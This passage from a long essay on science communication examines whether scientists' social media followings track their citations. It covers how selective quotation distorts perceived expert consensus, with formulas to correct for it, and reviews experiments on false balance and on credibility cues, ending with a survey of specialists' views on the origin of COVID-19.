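Garg and Fetzer linked the accounts of 99,274 academics in 174 countries to their publications and analysed their activity from 2016 to 2022. The correlation between citations and followers was 0.090, so a linear relationship with citations would account for less than 1% of the variation in followers. The correlation between citations and likes was slightly negative, at −0.024. They concluded that many prominent academics online owe their visibility more to public engagement than to scholarship.

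Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, found what looks like the opposite. They identified about 477,000 scientists who had tweeted about research papers, and compared the citations of 386,000 of them with the average for scientists in the same field who had started publishing at about the same time. Those with few followers had on average 5 times as many citations as their peers, and those with the most followers had 15 times as many.

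Taken at face value, the first study suggests ignoring follower counts, and the second suggests that popular scientists are among the most accomplished in their fields.

### How both results can be right

Follower and citation counts are both extremely uneven. In Garg and Fetzer's data, academics had an average of 1,113 followers and a median of 533, and one account had more than a million. The average number of citations was 1,370 and the median was 213. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, and in data this uneven, a few enormous accounts can largely determine its value.

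Follower and citation counts can be almost uncorrelated even when average citations rise steeply with followers. To illustrate this, we assume that the logarithms of both counts follow bell curves, chosen to match the averages and medians that Garg and Fetzer report. For the raw counts to have a correlation of 0.09, the logarithms must have a correlation of about 0.31. In this model, average citations triple with every tenfold increase in followers. The real follower counts are even more uneven than the model's, so the figure of 0.31 is only an illustration.

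Yang and colleagues also compared scientists with their peers, while the correlation of 0.090 combines scientists from all fields and career stages. The next table uses four invented scientists to show how combining groups can affect a correlation.

| Scientist | Citations | Followers | Citations divided by the average for the same career stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career A | 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
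| Early-career B | 300 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Senior C | 3,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Senior D | 9,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 |

At each career stage, the scientist with three times the citations has three times the followers. But the older scientists have many more citations and fewer followers, so across all four the correlation between the raw counts is −0.19. If we replace raw citations with the last column, the correlation with followers becomes 0.80. Differences between fields can hide the relationship in the same way, because a biologist and a historian with equal standing may have very different citation counts.

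The averages in the second study can also hide wide variation. If nine out of ten popular scientists were cited as often as their peers and the tenth 141 times as often, the average would be 15. The typical scientist with a large following may therefore have a citation rate much closer to that of their peers than the average suggests. Even scientists with few followers averaged 5 times as many citations as their peers, perhaps because the peer group included many people who published once or twice and then left research.

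Finally, the two teams studied different people. Garg and Fetzer looked for academics who were active on Twitter early and late in the study period, whatever they tweeted about. Yang and colleagues started with accounts that had mentioned scientific papers and matched them to researchers by looking for people who tweeted about their own work. That method favors scientists who use Twitter to discuss research and would miss a professor who tweets only about politics.

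A large following is, on average, a modestly good sign of a scientist's standing among peers, but it is weak evidence about any one person. It is not the warning sign that Hall's joke suggested. By his formula, someone with the median number of citations and the median 533 followers in Garg and Fetzer's data would have a K of 2.2, and a doctoral student with ten citations and the same following would be a Science Kardashian.

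Yang and colleagues also give some support to Allen's defence of tweeting. Scientists, especially those with many followers, shared papers that were more highly cited than others from the same field and year. They mostly shared work from their own area of expertise, and more than 75% of their tweets about papers concerned research from other universities. The general public did worse in its posts about COVID-19, giving contrarian papers far more than their share of attention.

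### Followers and relevant expertise

An outsider can't tell from either study's main comparison whether a popular scientist is an expert on the question at hand. A small study of critical care, the treatment of patients in intensive care, suggests that many are not. Munoz-Acuna, Leibowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of top influencers in critical care medicine "twitterverse"*, used commercial software to rank the 250 most influential Twitter accounts on the subject during the first year of the pandemic. Only 14 of the top 50 influencers had formal training in critical care, while 35 specialized in emergency medicine.

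They then compared the top 50 with those ranked 201 to 250. The first group had a median of 15,118 followers and the second 3,699, but their median citations were almost the same, at 222 and 234. A reader choosing between two well-known accounts would therefore have learned nothing about their research records from the number of followers. The comparison does not show that citations are unrelated to popularity among doctors in general, because everyone in both groups was already popular.

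Garg and Fetzer found a related pattern in tweets about climate change. They used language models to classify posts as supporting action, opposing it or neutral, and scored each academic from −1 (opposing) to 1 (supporting). Academics with a large reach but no expertise in the subject averaged 0.07, compared with 0.13 for experts with a large reach and 0.16 for experts with a small reach. Only about 2% of the classified climate posts opposed action, so the gap probably reflects differences in how often academics expressed support, rather than opposition from popular academics. Even so, someone who followed the most popular academics without checking their fields would have seen less support for climate action than the experts expressed.

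### Whether followers bring citations

Citations and followers could also go together because fame attracts citations. If so, citation counts partly reflect visibility rather than scientific standing. Lessmann and Önder (2023), in *Do Twitter’s Science Stars Get a Citation Premium?*, investigated this using *Science*’s 2014 list of the scientists with the most Twitter followers. They compared older papers by 13 scientists on the list who had done research relevant to COVID-19 with papers that 20 of their co-authors had written without them.

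The stars' papers were already receiving about 1.5 more citations a year than the co-authors' papers. After the pandemic began, the gap grew by about 1.07 citations per paper per year. It had also grown by about 1.06 after *Science* published the list. The papers had not changed, so Lessmann and Önder attribute the extra citations to the stars' visibility. They found no robust effect for people with a high K.

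The result is fragile because it is based on only 33 scientists, and the effect of the 2014 list is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The pandemic may also have made the stars' topics more useful to other researchers.

Experiments on individual papers have found less evidence that social media promotion increases citations. Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020), in *If I tweet will you cite later?*, followed up a trial in which a public health journal promoted randomly chosen papers on social media. After at least two years, the promotion had made no difference to downloads or citations. Betz, Giordano and colleagues, in *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, found that tweets from a journal's official account brought papers more attention online but did not significantly increase their citations after about a year.

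These trials tested a few posts by a journal, which is much weaker publicity than years of fame, so they do not rule out the effect that Lessmann and Önder describe. If that effect is real, an outsider impressed by both a scientist's many followers and their many citations may be counting some of the same fame twice.

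## How selected commentary misleads, and how to correct for it

If journalists or social media users pass on one view more readily than another, the mix of scientists a reader hears from can mislead them about how opinion is divided in the field. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the process that picks the cases we see is related to what we want to know. If we know how strong the preference is, we can use the quotations to estimate how the field is actually divided.

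### From quotations back to the field

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists: 900 hold view A and 100 hold view B. Over a year, journalists quote each supporter of A once and each supporter of B nine times, because disagreement makes a better story. Readers then see 900 quotations for each view, and the field looks evenly split.

To correct for this, let b be the true share of scientists who hold B, and let w be how many times as likely journalists are to quote a B-holder as an A-holder. Quotations for B are then proportional to wb and quotations for A to 1 − b, so B's share of all quotations is:

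s = wb / (wb + 1 − b)

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = s / (s + w(1 − s))

In the example, s is 0.5 and w is 9, so b is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 10%. The correction is easier to remember in odds. The odds of B in the field equal the odds of B among the quotations divided by w.

The answer depends heavily on w, as the table shows.

| How many times as likely journalists are to quote a B-holder (w) | True share of B if it has 20% of quotations | If it has 50% | If it has 80% |
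|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 9 | 3% | 10% | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

An even split in the news could mean that two thirds of the field hold B or that one in twenty do. The top row covers cases in which experts who hold B keep quiet, perhaps because they fear for their careers.

An outsider rarely knows w, and a value from one topic may not fit another. Efstratiou and colleagues compared Twitter posts on COVID-19 with published research. If we treat contrarian users' share of the posts as s and the contrarian share of the papers as b, w is about 19 for vaccines but only 3.4 for drug treatments. Someone who used 3.4 for the vaccine posts would have estimated that 20% of the vaccine papers were contrarian, but the measured share was 4.2%.

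If a programme always invites one guest from each side, the correction fails. Its w is 9 when 10% of the field dissents and 99 when 1% does, so the audience sees an even split in both cases and cannot learn the true share of dissenters from the guests.

The formula also leaves out scientists who have no firm view, and reporters looking for a clear answer tend to pass over them. Suppose 30% of a field holds A, 10% holds B and 60% is unsure. If nobody quotes the unsure scientists, even a perfect correction will put B at 25%, its share among scientists with a firm view.

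It is often more useful to ask how large w would have to be. Suppose a reader follows the news about the food preservative for a month and counts ten scientists, three of whom call it harmless. If fewer than 5% of the field held that view, w would have to be at least eight, meaning that reporters were at least eight times as likely to quote a scientist who held it as one who didn't. If the reader thinks w is between 3 and 20, the true share is between about 12% and 2%. Ten people are also a small sample. Even if half of the scientists whom reporters might quote called the preservative harmless, there would be a 17% chance of finding three or fewer among the ten. A survey of the field, where one exists, is better than these calculations because it measures b directly.

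### Why one dissenter is weak evidence

Often an outsider hears about only one dissenter, and what matters then is how many experts someone could have searched to find that person. Suppose that when a claim is true, each expert still has a 1% chance of rejecting it. In a field of 500 experts who judge independently, the chance that at least one rejects it is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of rejecting the claim if it is false. At least one expert is then practically certain to dissent. Dissent is almost as likely if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.993, and an outsider who was 90% sure of the claim should still be 89.9% sure.

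The next table shows how this changes with the number of experts whom a reporter looking for a dissenter could have called.

| Experts available | Chance of at least one dissenter if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability of the claim after finding one, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 23% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% | 35% |
| 50 | 39% | Almost 100% | 78% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% | 89.9% |

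We should change our minds if an expert picked at random rejects the claim, but we should hardly react if a producer went through 500 experts to find one who does, even if she has the same credentials and gives the same interview. Experts who share a teacher or a method may also dissent together, which makes it more likely that a field has no dissenters. If the 500 experts formed 50 groups of ten, and the members of each group always agreed with each other, the chance of at least one dissenter would fall to 39%.

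The number of dissenters is much more informative than the existence of one. On these figures, we would expect about five dissenters among the 500 if the claim is true and about 150 if it is false, and we could easily tell those apart with a survey.

As with petitions, a very small minority of a large profession can include enough people to be conspicuous. In *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) mapped 7,720 accounts using more than 4.2 million posts from April 2021. By "perceived experts" they mean people who appear to be medical professionals or biomedical scientists.

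### When a dissenter should change our minds

Dissenters are sometimes right, and an outsider who ignored them all would miss those cases. Dissenters deserve more attention when they offer an argument others can check, present new data, or say something that goes against their own interests.

A checkable argument is the best of these because it can be judged without trusting the person who makes it. An arithmetic error is still an error even if a reporter called many people before finding the one who noticed it. In the German dispute over nitrogen oxides, this kind of check counted against the dissenter, Köhler, when a newspaper found his arithmetic error. Most scientific arguments are harder to check than arithmetic. For those, an outsider can wait to see whether specialists correct their work, explain why the objection fails, or ignore it.

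New data matter because the existing consensus could not have taken them into account. A specialist who repeats an old objection tells us little, since colleagues have presumably heard it, but one who reports a new trial may change colleagues' opinions as well as ours. But the new results we hear about are also selected. If 100 teams test a harmless preservative at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will find an effect by chance, and those five are the most likely to make the news. We should therefore give more weight to a new result if the researchers published their plan in advance or another team has repeated the finding.

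A statement against interest is informative because fewer people would make it without a good reason. Suppose a scientist works for the company that makes the preservative. If it damages the kidneys, she has a 20% chance of saying so publicly, and if it does not, she has a 1% chance of mistakenly saying that it does. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a 50% probability of harm to 95%. Her assurance that the preservative is safe would have raised the probability of safety only from 50% to 55%, because she would probably have said the same if it were harmful.

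Even this kind of evidence is weaker if someone has searched for it. If the company employs 500 such scientists, at least one will probably give a mistaken warning. It can also be hard to tell where a person's interests lie. A professor who attacks the consensus may lose friends in the department but gain a book contract and a large audience.

### Experiments on false balance

Readers can correct for selection only if they notice it and give it enough weight. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes a 1980 experiment in which people saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even when they knew the interviewer had chosen him for his unusual cruelty, they generalized from him to other prison guards.

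Koehler tested whether something similar happens with experts. He gave people an exact tally of expert opinion and also showed some of them a comment from each side. People could judge how far the experts agreed from the tally alone.

His first three experiments used film reviews. About 800 Americans, recruited online, saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. The critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. One group also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review of each film, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review website.

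People who had read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. The difference in points was often tiny. In the first experiment, people who had read the excerpts rated the well-liked films 34.3 points higher than the others on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.4 points for those who had seen only the tally.

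The excerpts had a much larger effect on people's general impression of how much the critics agreed. In the third experiment, people who had read the opposing excerpts gave agreement an average rating of 2.5, compared with 3.6 among those who had seen only the tally and 4.5 among those who had read two typical reviews. But one of the questions was whether reviews of a film often disagreed, and someone who had just read ten pairs of opposing reviews could reasonably answer yes.

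Koehler's last experiment resembled news coverage more closely. It used verdicts from a University of Chicago panel of leading economists, and each of the 393 participants included in the analysis saw the verdict on one statement.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
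| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Again, some participants also read one comment from each side. The comments lowered their ratings of agreement on the first two statements and made little difference on the others. These participants were also less inclined to say that the economists agreed enough on those two statements to guide government policy. The order of the tally and the comments made no difference to the ratings of agreement.

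The effect was real but modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the combined ratings. It was not statistically significant on the question that came closest to asking for an estimate of opinion across the field, which was how many of 20 further economists would agree. Participants may have known roughly what the numbers were and still felt that the experts were in conflict. The comments also gave reasons, which a reader may learn from. For example, the economist quoted against higher taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

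Koehler's experiments were about films and economics, and he did not claim that the results would be the same in natural science. He reviewed earlier experiments on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, in which balanced articles made readers think experts disagreed more. Studies of other scientific topics had mixed results.

Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments on false balance about climate change. Imundo (2021) reports that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change if they then read a statement stressing how widely experts agree.

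This result is compatible with Koehler's. He showed that the tally did not cancel the effect of the comments, but because all of his participants saw it, he could not show how much worse their judgements would have been without it. Together the studies suggest that journalists who quote a dissenter should also say how many experts share the dissenter's view, and should expect this to remove only part of the distortion. Presentation may matter too. In one of the vaccine studies that Koehler cites, numbers worked better with a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view.

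### What happens when people learn the size of the consensus

A simpler approach is to tell people the figure without quoting anyone. Većkalov and colleagues tried this with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

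Before reading anything, participants put the consensus at 85% on average, 12 points too low. The averages ranged from 76% in the Chinese sample to about 90% in the German one. The next table shows the effect of the 97% message in standard deviations. In the last column, we convert each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the message would score higher than one who did not. A chance of 50% means the message had no effect.

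| Outcome | Effect | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the consensus | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are causing climate change | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The evidence slightly favored no effect on support for public action. Adding the 88% figure did not raise belief, worry or support beyond their levels after the first message.

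People may defer to scientists even though their beliefs changed little in response to the figure. Most participants already thought that a large majority of scientists agreed, so learning that the figure is 97% rather than 85% gives them little reason to revise a belief they probably held already. Support for a policy also depends on its costs and on what people value, and people learn about neither from a count of scientists.

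The message improved estimates of the consensus more among people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists, apparently because their first estimates were further off. This is encouraging, because some theories predict that such people will reject the message or move the other way. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critique of research on consensus messages, cites American studies with less encouraging results. In one, the message had no effect on support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. In another, it did not change beliefs about climate change.

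The samples in the 27-country test were not representative. Većkalov and colleagues recruited through social media, 68% of the participants had a university degree, and Lebanon contributed only nine people. Because educated people tend to know more about the consensus, the message might have a larger effect on the general public.

### Follower counts, likes and titles

On social media, readers see signs of popularity next to almost every post. In *Effects of relational characteristics of an answerer on perceived credibility*, Lee tested whether such signs make a post more convincing. He showed 133 South Korean students a Facebook post recommending a statistics textbook. Some students were shown a writer with 2 followers, and others a writer with 1,003.

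The larger following raised the average believability rating from 4.24 to 4.71 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance. The believability result would miss the stricter threshold that researchers often apply when testing three outcomes at once. In a second experiment with 85 students, Lee compared a writer who had 10 friends with one who had 1,222. Believability rose more, from 3.80 to 4.53, and trustworthiness also rose significantly.

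Other studies have found no such effect. In *Popularity or Partisanship* (2025), neither teenagers nor adults considered tweets more credible when they showed more signs of popularity. Nowak (2025), in *Scientists in the Public Spotlight*, found that the source's familiarity and reputation affected how credible 200 people considered short science videos, but the number of likes did not. A review of research on health communication, *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content*, describes the findings on followers, likes and retweets as inconsistent.

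So a large following probably adds little to the credibility of any one post. It matters more because it lets more people see the post, which means a higher w in the selection model. Those people may also get a less accurate version of the research. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) compared about 182,000 pairs of tweets and scientific findings and found that accounts with more followers tended to stray further from the original meaning.

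Professional titles have a clearer effect on readers. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, asked 180 people how much they trusted a medical statement before and after they saw it in a post. Readers moved on average 18% of the way from their first opinion to complete trust when the writer's display name included "Dr.", and 0.3% when the writer had no title.

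A relevant medical background in the writer's profile made no significant difference, and neither did a link to a scientific source. The study may have been too small to detect weaker effects, but it suggests that readers notice the title more than the writer's relevant expertise.

*Who is perceived to be an expert on COVID-19 vaccines* (Jalbert, Harris and Williams, 2025) found in four experiments that biomedical credentials made Twitter users seem more expert, even to unvaccinated and conservative participants. Doctors on both sides of the vaccine debate can display their credentials, so both sides gain credibility.

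Li and colleagues used their results in a computer model of a social network and concluded that encouraging experts to display their titles would bring public opinion closer to expert opinion. But all the experts in their model agree, so it cannot show what would happen if a dissenting minority displayed its titles more often than the majority did.

### How political posts affect a scientist's credibility

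Scientists can also lose credibility through what they post. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2022, 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a position on at least one of five political issues, including abortion, immigration and climate action, compared with 7% of other American users.

To find out how the public reacts, they showed a representative sample of 1,700 Americans invented academic profiles with political posts based on real tweets. They then repeated the experiment with 2,000 more people. A later version of the paper, *Politicized scientists* (2025), gives the total as 4,000 rather than 3,700. The table shows how the first sample rated scientists who posted about politics compared with neutral ones.

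| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The averages combine readers who reacted very differently. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones but trusted Republican scientists less, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. So readers judged credibility partly by whether they shared the scientist's politics, which is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

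The team also asked 135 journalists from several countries to rate such profiles. The journalists considered Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to choose their opinion pieces for a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the reductions were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives among them showed a comparable bias in the other direction.

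If real editors chose the same way, w for openly Republican scientists would be about 0.6. A group that made up 10% of a field would write only about 6% of the published opinion pieces, and readers would have to adjust its share upward. Some scientists may also keep quiet to avoid the penalty. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected political posts to damage their credibility more than such posts did in the experiments. Many said they hesitated to share political views online.

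## The origin of COVID-19: specialists surveyed and the public debate

Scientists also had reasons to keep quiet about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19, because the question soon became political. The public heard mostly from a few scientists who were very sure of their answer. Nobody surveyed specialists systematically for four years, until a 2024 survey made it possible to compare the public debate with the views of a broader group.

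### The two main hypotheses

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a panel of 27 specialists to investigate the origin of the virus. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) sets out the panel's two main hypotheses. One is a natural origin, in which a bat or another infected animal passed the virus to a person. The other is a research accident, in which someone caught the virus while collecting samples or after a safety failure in a laboratory.

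The panel separately considered a third possibility, that scientists had deliberately modified the virus before it escaped, and found no scientific evidence favouring this over natural evolution. In public debate, "lab leak" usually covers the escape of either a modified or a natural virus, although evidence against the first is not evidence against the second.

The case for a natural origin depends heavily on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold wild animals. Two studies from 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). A study from 2024 found that the virus and animals susceptible to it had been in the same part of the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on this research, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory escape.

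That figure depends on the accuracy of the list of early cases. The statisticians Stoyan and Chiu have argued that the data do not prove the market was the early centre of the outbreak, and the WHO panel thought people might have brought the virus there from elsewhere. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source.

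The case for an accident starts with the fact that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied coronaviruses, is in the same city as the first known outbreak. WHO asked China for health records of laboratory staff and documents on safety procedures but did not receive them. The panel concluded that it could neither rule out an accident nor prove one. The published evidence is a selected sample, because researchers have been able to study the market in some detail, but the records most likely to reveal an accident, if there was one, are not public.

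### Early statements by scientists

In February 2020, 27 public health scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The vaccine researcher Nikolai Petrovsky told InSight+ that the letter infuriated him because it seemed aimed at people like him who were not conspiracy theorists.

That November the campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported on emails showing that employees of EcoHealth Alliance had organized the letter. EcoHealth, an American nonprofit, had received US government money for coronavirus research with the Wuhan institute. Its president, Peter Daszak, was one of the letter's 27 signatories, who declared no competing interests. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him in June 2021.

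The letter was weak evidence of a natural origin, because EcoHealth had a reason to organize it whether or not the virus had escaped from a laboratory. EcoHealth's interest did not make the letter false, but readers could not take that interest into account until they knew who had organized the letter.

In March 2020 the virologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote, "We do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The paper had been read about three million times within weeks, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Visual timeline*. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in *The New York Times* that its argument relied largely on the virus's genome. A genome may contain signs of engineering, but it reveals much less about whether a researcher caught an unmodified virus from a bat sample.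 The microbiologist David Relman told Zimmer and Gorman that the paper did not provide evidence for its conclusions.

Emails and messages that later became public showed that Andersen had been less certain in private. On 31 January 2020 he wrote to the US health official Anthony Fauci that some features of the genome potentially looked engineered. Andersen has said he changed his mind as new data arrived, as scientists should, which could explain the difference between January and March. But in April, after the paper had appeared, he told his co-authors he was still not fully convinced that laboratory culture had played no part, so the published sentence seems to have been firmer than his own view.

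### Scientists who took an accident seriously

In May 2021, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a more balanced appraisal of the laboratory hypothesis, as Portside describes. They included Relman, Worobey and the molecular biologist Alina Chan. Andersen complained to *The New York Times* of a "false equivalence" between the two explanations.

The signers had asked for an investigation without claiming that an accident had happened, and they later reached different conclusions. Doucleff (2021) reported for NPR, in *New Analysis Reveals Fresh Clues About The Origins Of COVID-19*, that Worobey had backed away from the laboratory theory. Chan became one of the theory's best-known advocates and told NPR (2024) that she was not ashamed of her analysis. Worobey's later support for a market origin is somewhat more informative than the same opinion from someone who had dismissed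 an accident from the start, because he had publicly argued for taking both explanations seriously.

Others, such as the chemist Richard Ebright, were more certain. He told a US Senate hearing in June 2024 that "a large preponderance of evidence" pointed to a research accident (Ebright, in *Richard Ebright's Testimony on the Origins of COVID-19*). In his written testimony, he said he studies how bacteria make RNA and how to treat resistant infections. He also sits on his university's biosafety committee and co-founded Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns on risky virus research. Ballantyne would call the origin of the virus a hybridized question, one that requires expertise from more than one field. Ebright has relevant expertise in how laboratories fail, but less claim to expertise in how coronaviruses evolve or how an outbreak spreads through a city.

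On the other side, the virologist Angela Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, called the evidence "incompatible with all lab leak hypotheses proposed". An outsider who heard them both would not have learned how many of their colleagues agreed with either.

### What 168 specialists answered

The philosopher and filmmaker John Halstead was making a documentary about the pandemic's origin and found many claims about what most experts thought, but no data. He took the problem to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, which commissioned a survey from the company Nemesys Insights. In February 2024, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues published the results in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

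They invited 1,138 specialists and received usable answers from 168 in 47 countries: 78 epidemiologists, 74 virologists and 16 others, who worked on biosafety or evolutionary genetics. Each person anonymously divided 100% among a natural origin, a research accident and any other cause. On average they gave 77% to a natural origin, 21% to an accident and 2% to something else. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90%, because a few who thought it unlikely lowered the average.

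The full range of answers is more informative than the averages.

| Probability given to a natural origin | Specialists | Share of the 168 |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100% | 42 | 25% |
| 76–95% | 68 | 40% |
| 51–75% | 26 | 15% |
| Exactly 50% | 9 | 5% |
| Below 50% | 23 | 14% |

Ackerman and colleagues report that one in five specialists put at least 50% on an origin other than natural spillover. Nine of these 32 people, shown in the last two rows, put it at exactly 50%, so only 14% leaned away from a natural origin. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, called the "21% bent in favour" of an accident huge and inferred that there was a silent minority. But 21% is the average probability the specialists gave to an accident, not the share who favoured one. If every specialist had given an accident a 21% chance, the average would have been the same, even though none of them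 favoured it.

The table also shows that a quarter of the specialists were, like Rasmussen, nearly certain of a natural origin. Only five of the 168, or 3%, gave it a probability of 10% or less. A programme that invited one guest from each extreme would have given equal weight to a common view and a very rare one.

Most specialists still wanted more research. About 51% saw major gaps in what is known, 37% thought the topic well studied but wanted some further work, and 12% wanted none. Wain-Hobson asked how scientists could hold strong opinions if major gaps remained. But someone can be 90% sure that the virus came from an animal without knowing which animal, or where and when it infected the first person.

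### The 970 who did not answer

The completion rate was 15%, meaning that the team got usable answers from 15% of the people it invited. The other 970 may have ignored the email, declined or given up partway through, and nobody knows what they think. We can still calculate the limits of what they could change. Of those who replied, 136 gave a natural origin more than 50%. If none of the 970 would have done so, or all of them would, the shares of all the people invited would be:

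lowest possible share = 136 / 1,138 ≈ 12%

highest possible share = (136 + 970) / 1,138 ≈ 97%

The survey alone therefore cannot prove that most of the invited specialists favoured a natural origin. But the lower limit holds only if the 970 people who did not reply differ completely from the 168 who did. A natural origin would lose its majority among everyone invited only if fewer than 45% of the 970 favoured it, compared with 81% of those who replied.

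Replying to the survey can also be treated as a selection effect, like being quoted. The invited specialists would have been evenly split only if those who favoured a natural origin were about 4.25 times as likely to reply as everyone else. If they were twice as likely to reply, the true share of invited specialists favouring a natural origin would be 68%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 89%.

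The bias could run in either direction. People who suspected an accident may have welcomed a chance to say so anonymously, or may have distrusted the promise of anonymity. The organizers paid participants, which probably attracted some who had no strong feelings. A fourfold difference seems unlikely, so most of the people invited probably favored a natural origin, though perhaps by a smaller majority than those who replied.

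### Whom the survey left out

The team did not invite scientists in 60 countries and territories that Freedom House rates as "not free", including China and Russia, according to Medical Brief. It feared that honest answers could put the scientists in danger. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the result leaves out the views of scientists in China, who may know more than anyone about Wuhan's markets and laboratories but may also be the least free to discuss them.

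WHO's panel, by contrast, included members from China, Russia and Cambodia. These three members and a fourth, Carlos Morel, asked WHO not to list them as authors of the final assessment, and Morel also resigned. The assessment therefore has 23 authors, although news reports often attribute it to all 27 members. WHO did not give the four members' reasons.

Some critics objected that the survey team had used snowball sampling, in which people already invited could recommend others. Scientists may recommend colleagues who think as they do, which would make the sample less representative and the opinions less independent than one would expect from 168 respondents.

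Virologists also have an interest in the answer, because governments might restrict their research if one of their laboratories caused the pandemic. On average, virologists gave a natural origin a probability of 82.2% and epidemiologists gave it 72.4%. Ackerman and colleagues found that this gap was not statistically significant, but by our rough calculation from the published answers, it is close enough to the usual threshold that we should treat it as uncertain rather than zero. Virologists also put the chance that a laboratory accident will cause the next pandemic at 8% on average, compared with 21% among epidemiologists.

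But bias among virologists cannot directly explain the main result, because the epidemiologists alone still considered a natural origin much more likely. The bias could explain the result indirectly if epidemiologists had adopted what virologists told them. Like Goldman's followers, they would then add little to the evidence. The survey had no question about how respondents had formed their opinions.

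### DEFUSE and a paper that did not exist

The team asked respondents which of eight documents about the origin of COVID-19 they knew. Critics drew their strongest evidence from the answers, which are in the survey's annex.

In 2018, EcoHealth Alliance submitted a research proposal called DEFUSE to an American defence research agency, together with the Wuhan institute and laboratories in the United States. The agency rejected it. Many people who suspect a laboratory accident regard the proposal as a blueprint for making the virus. Only 22% of the specialists surveyed said they were familiar with it.

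Another was "Hanlen et al (2022)", a fake *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper that the team had invented to check whether people were answering carefully and honestly. 33% said they knew it, and a further 11% said they knew none of the documents. Gilles Demaneuf, a data scientist in a group that argues for a laboratory origin, wrote that at least 78% of the experts were "very badly informed" and that a third were "either lying or easily confused".

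The false claims are embarrassing, but some may have been honest mistakes. The invented paper had a believable title and appeared in a list of real ones, so a busy person could have mistaken it for one they had read. DEFUSE has a more distinctive name, which may be why fewer people claimed to know it. Still, people who claimed to know the invented paper might also have exaggerated about the real ones, so the share who actually knew DEFUSE could be below 22%.

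Ackerman and colleagues found that neither familiarity with the documents nor claiming to know the invented paper made a significant difference to people's beliefs about the origin. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, added that a person can have significant expertise without knowing every study. The finding is weak evidence against the idea that better-informed specialists secretly favoured an accident. About 37 people said they knew DEFUSE, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of less than about nine percentage points. Self-reports are also a poor measure of knowledge when a third of people claim to know a nonexistent paper, and poor measures tend to hide real relationships.

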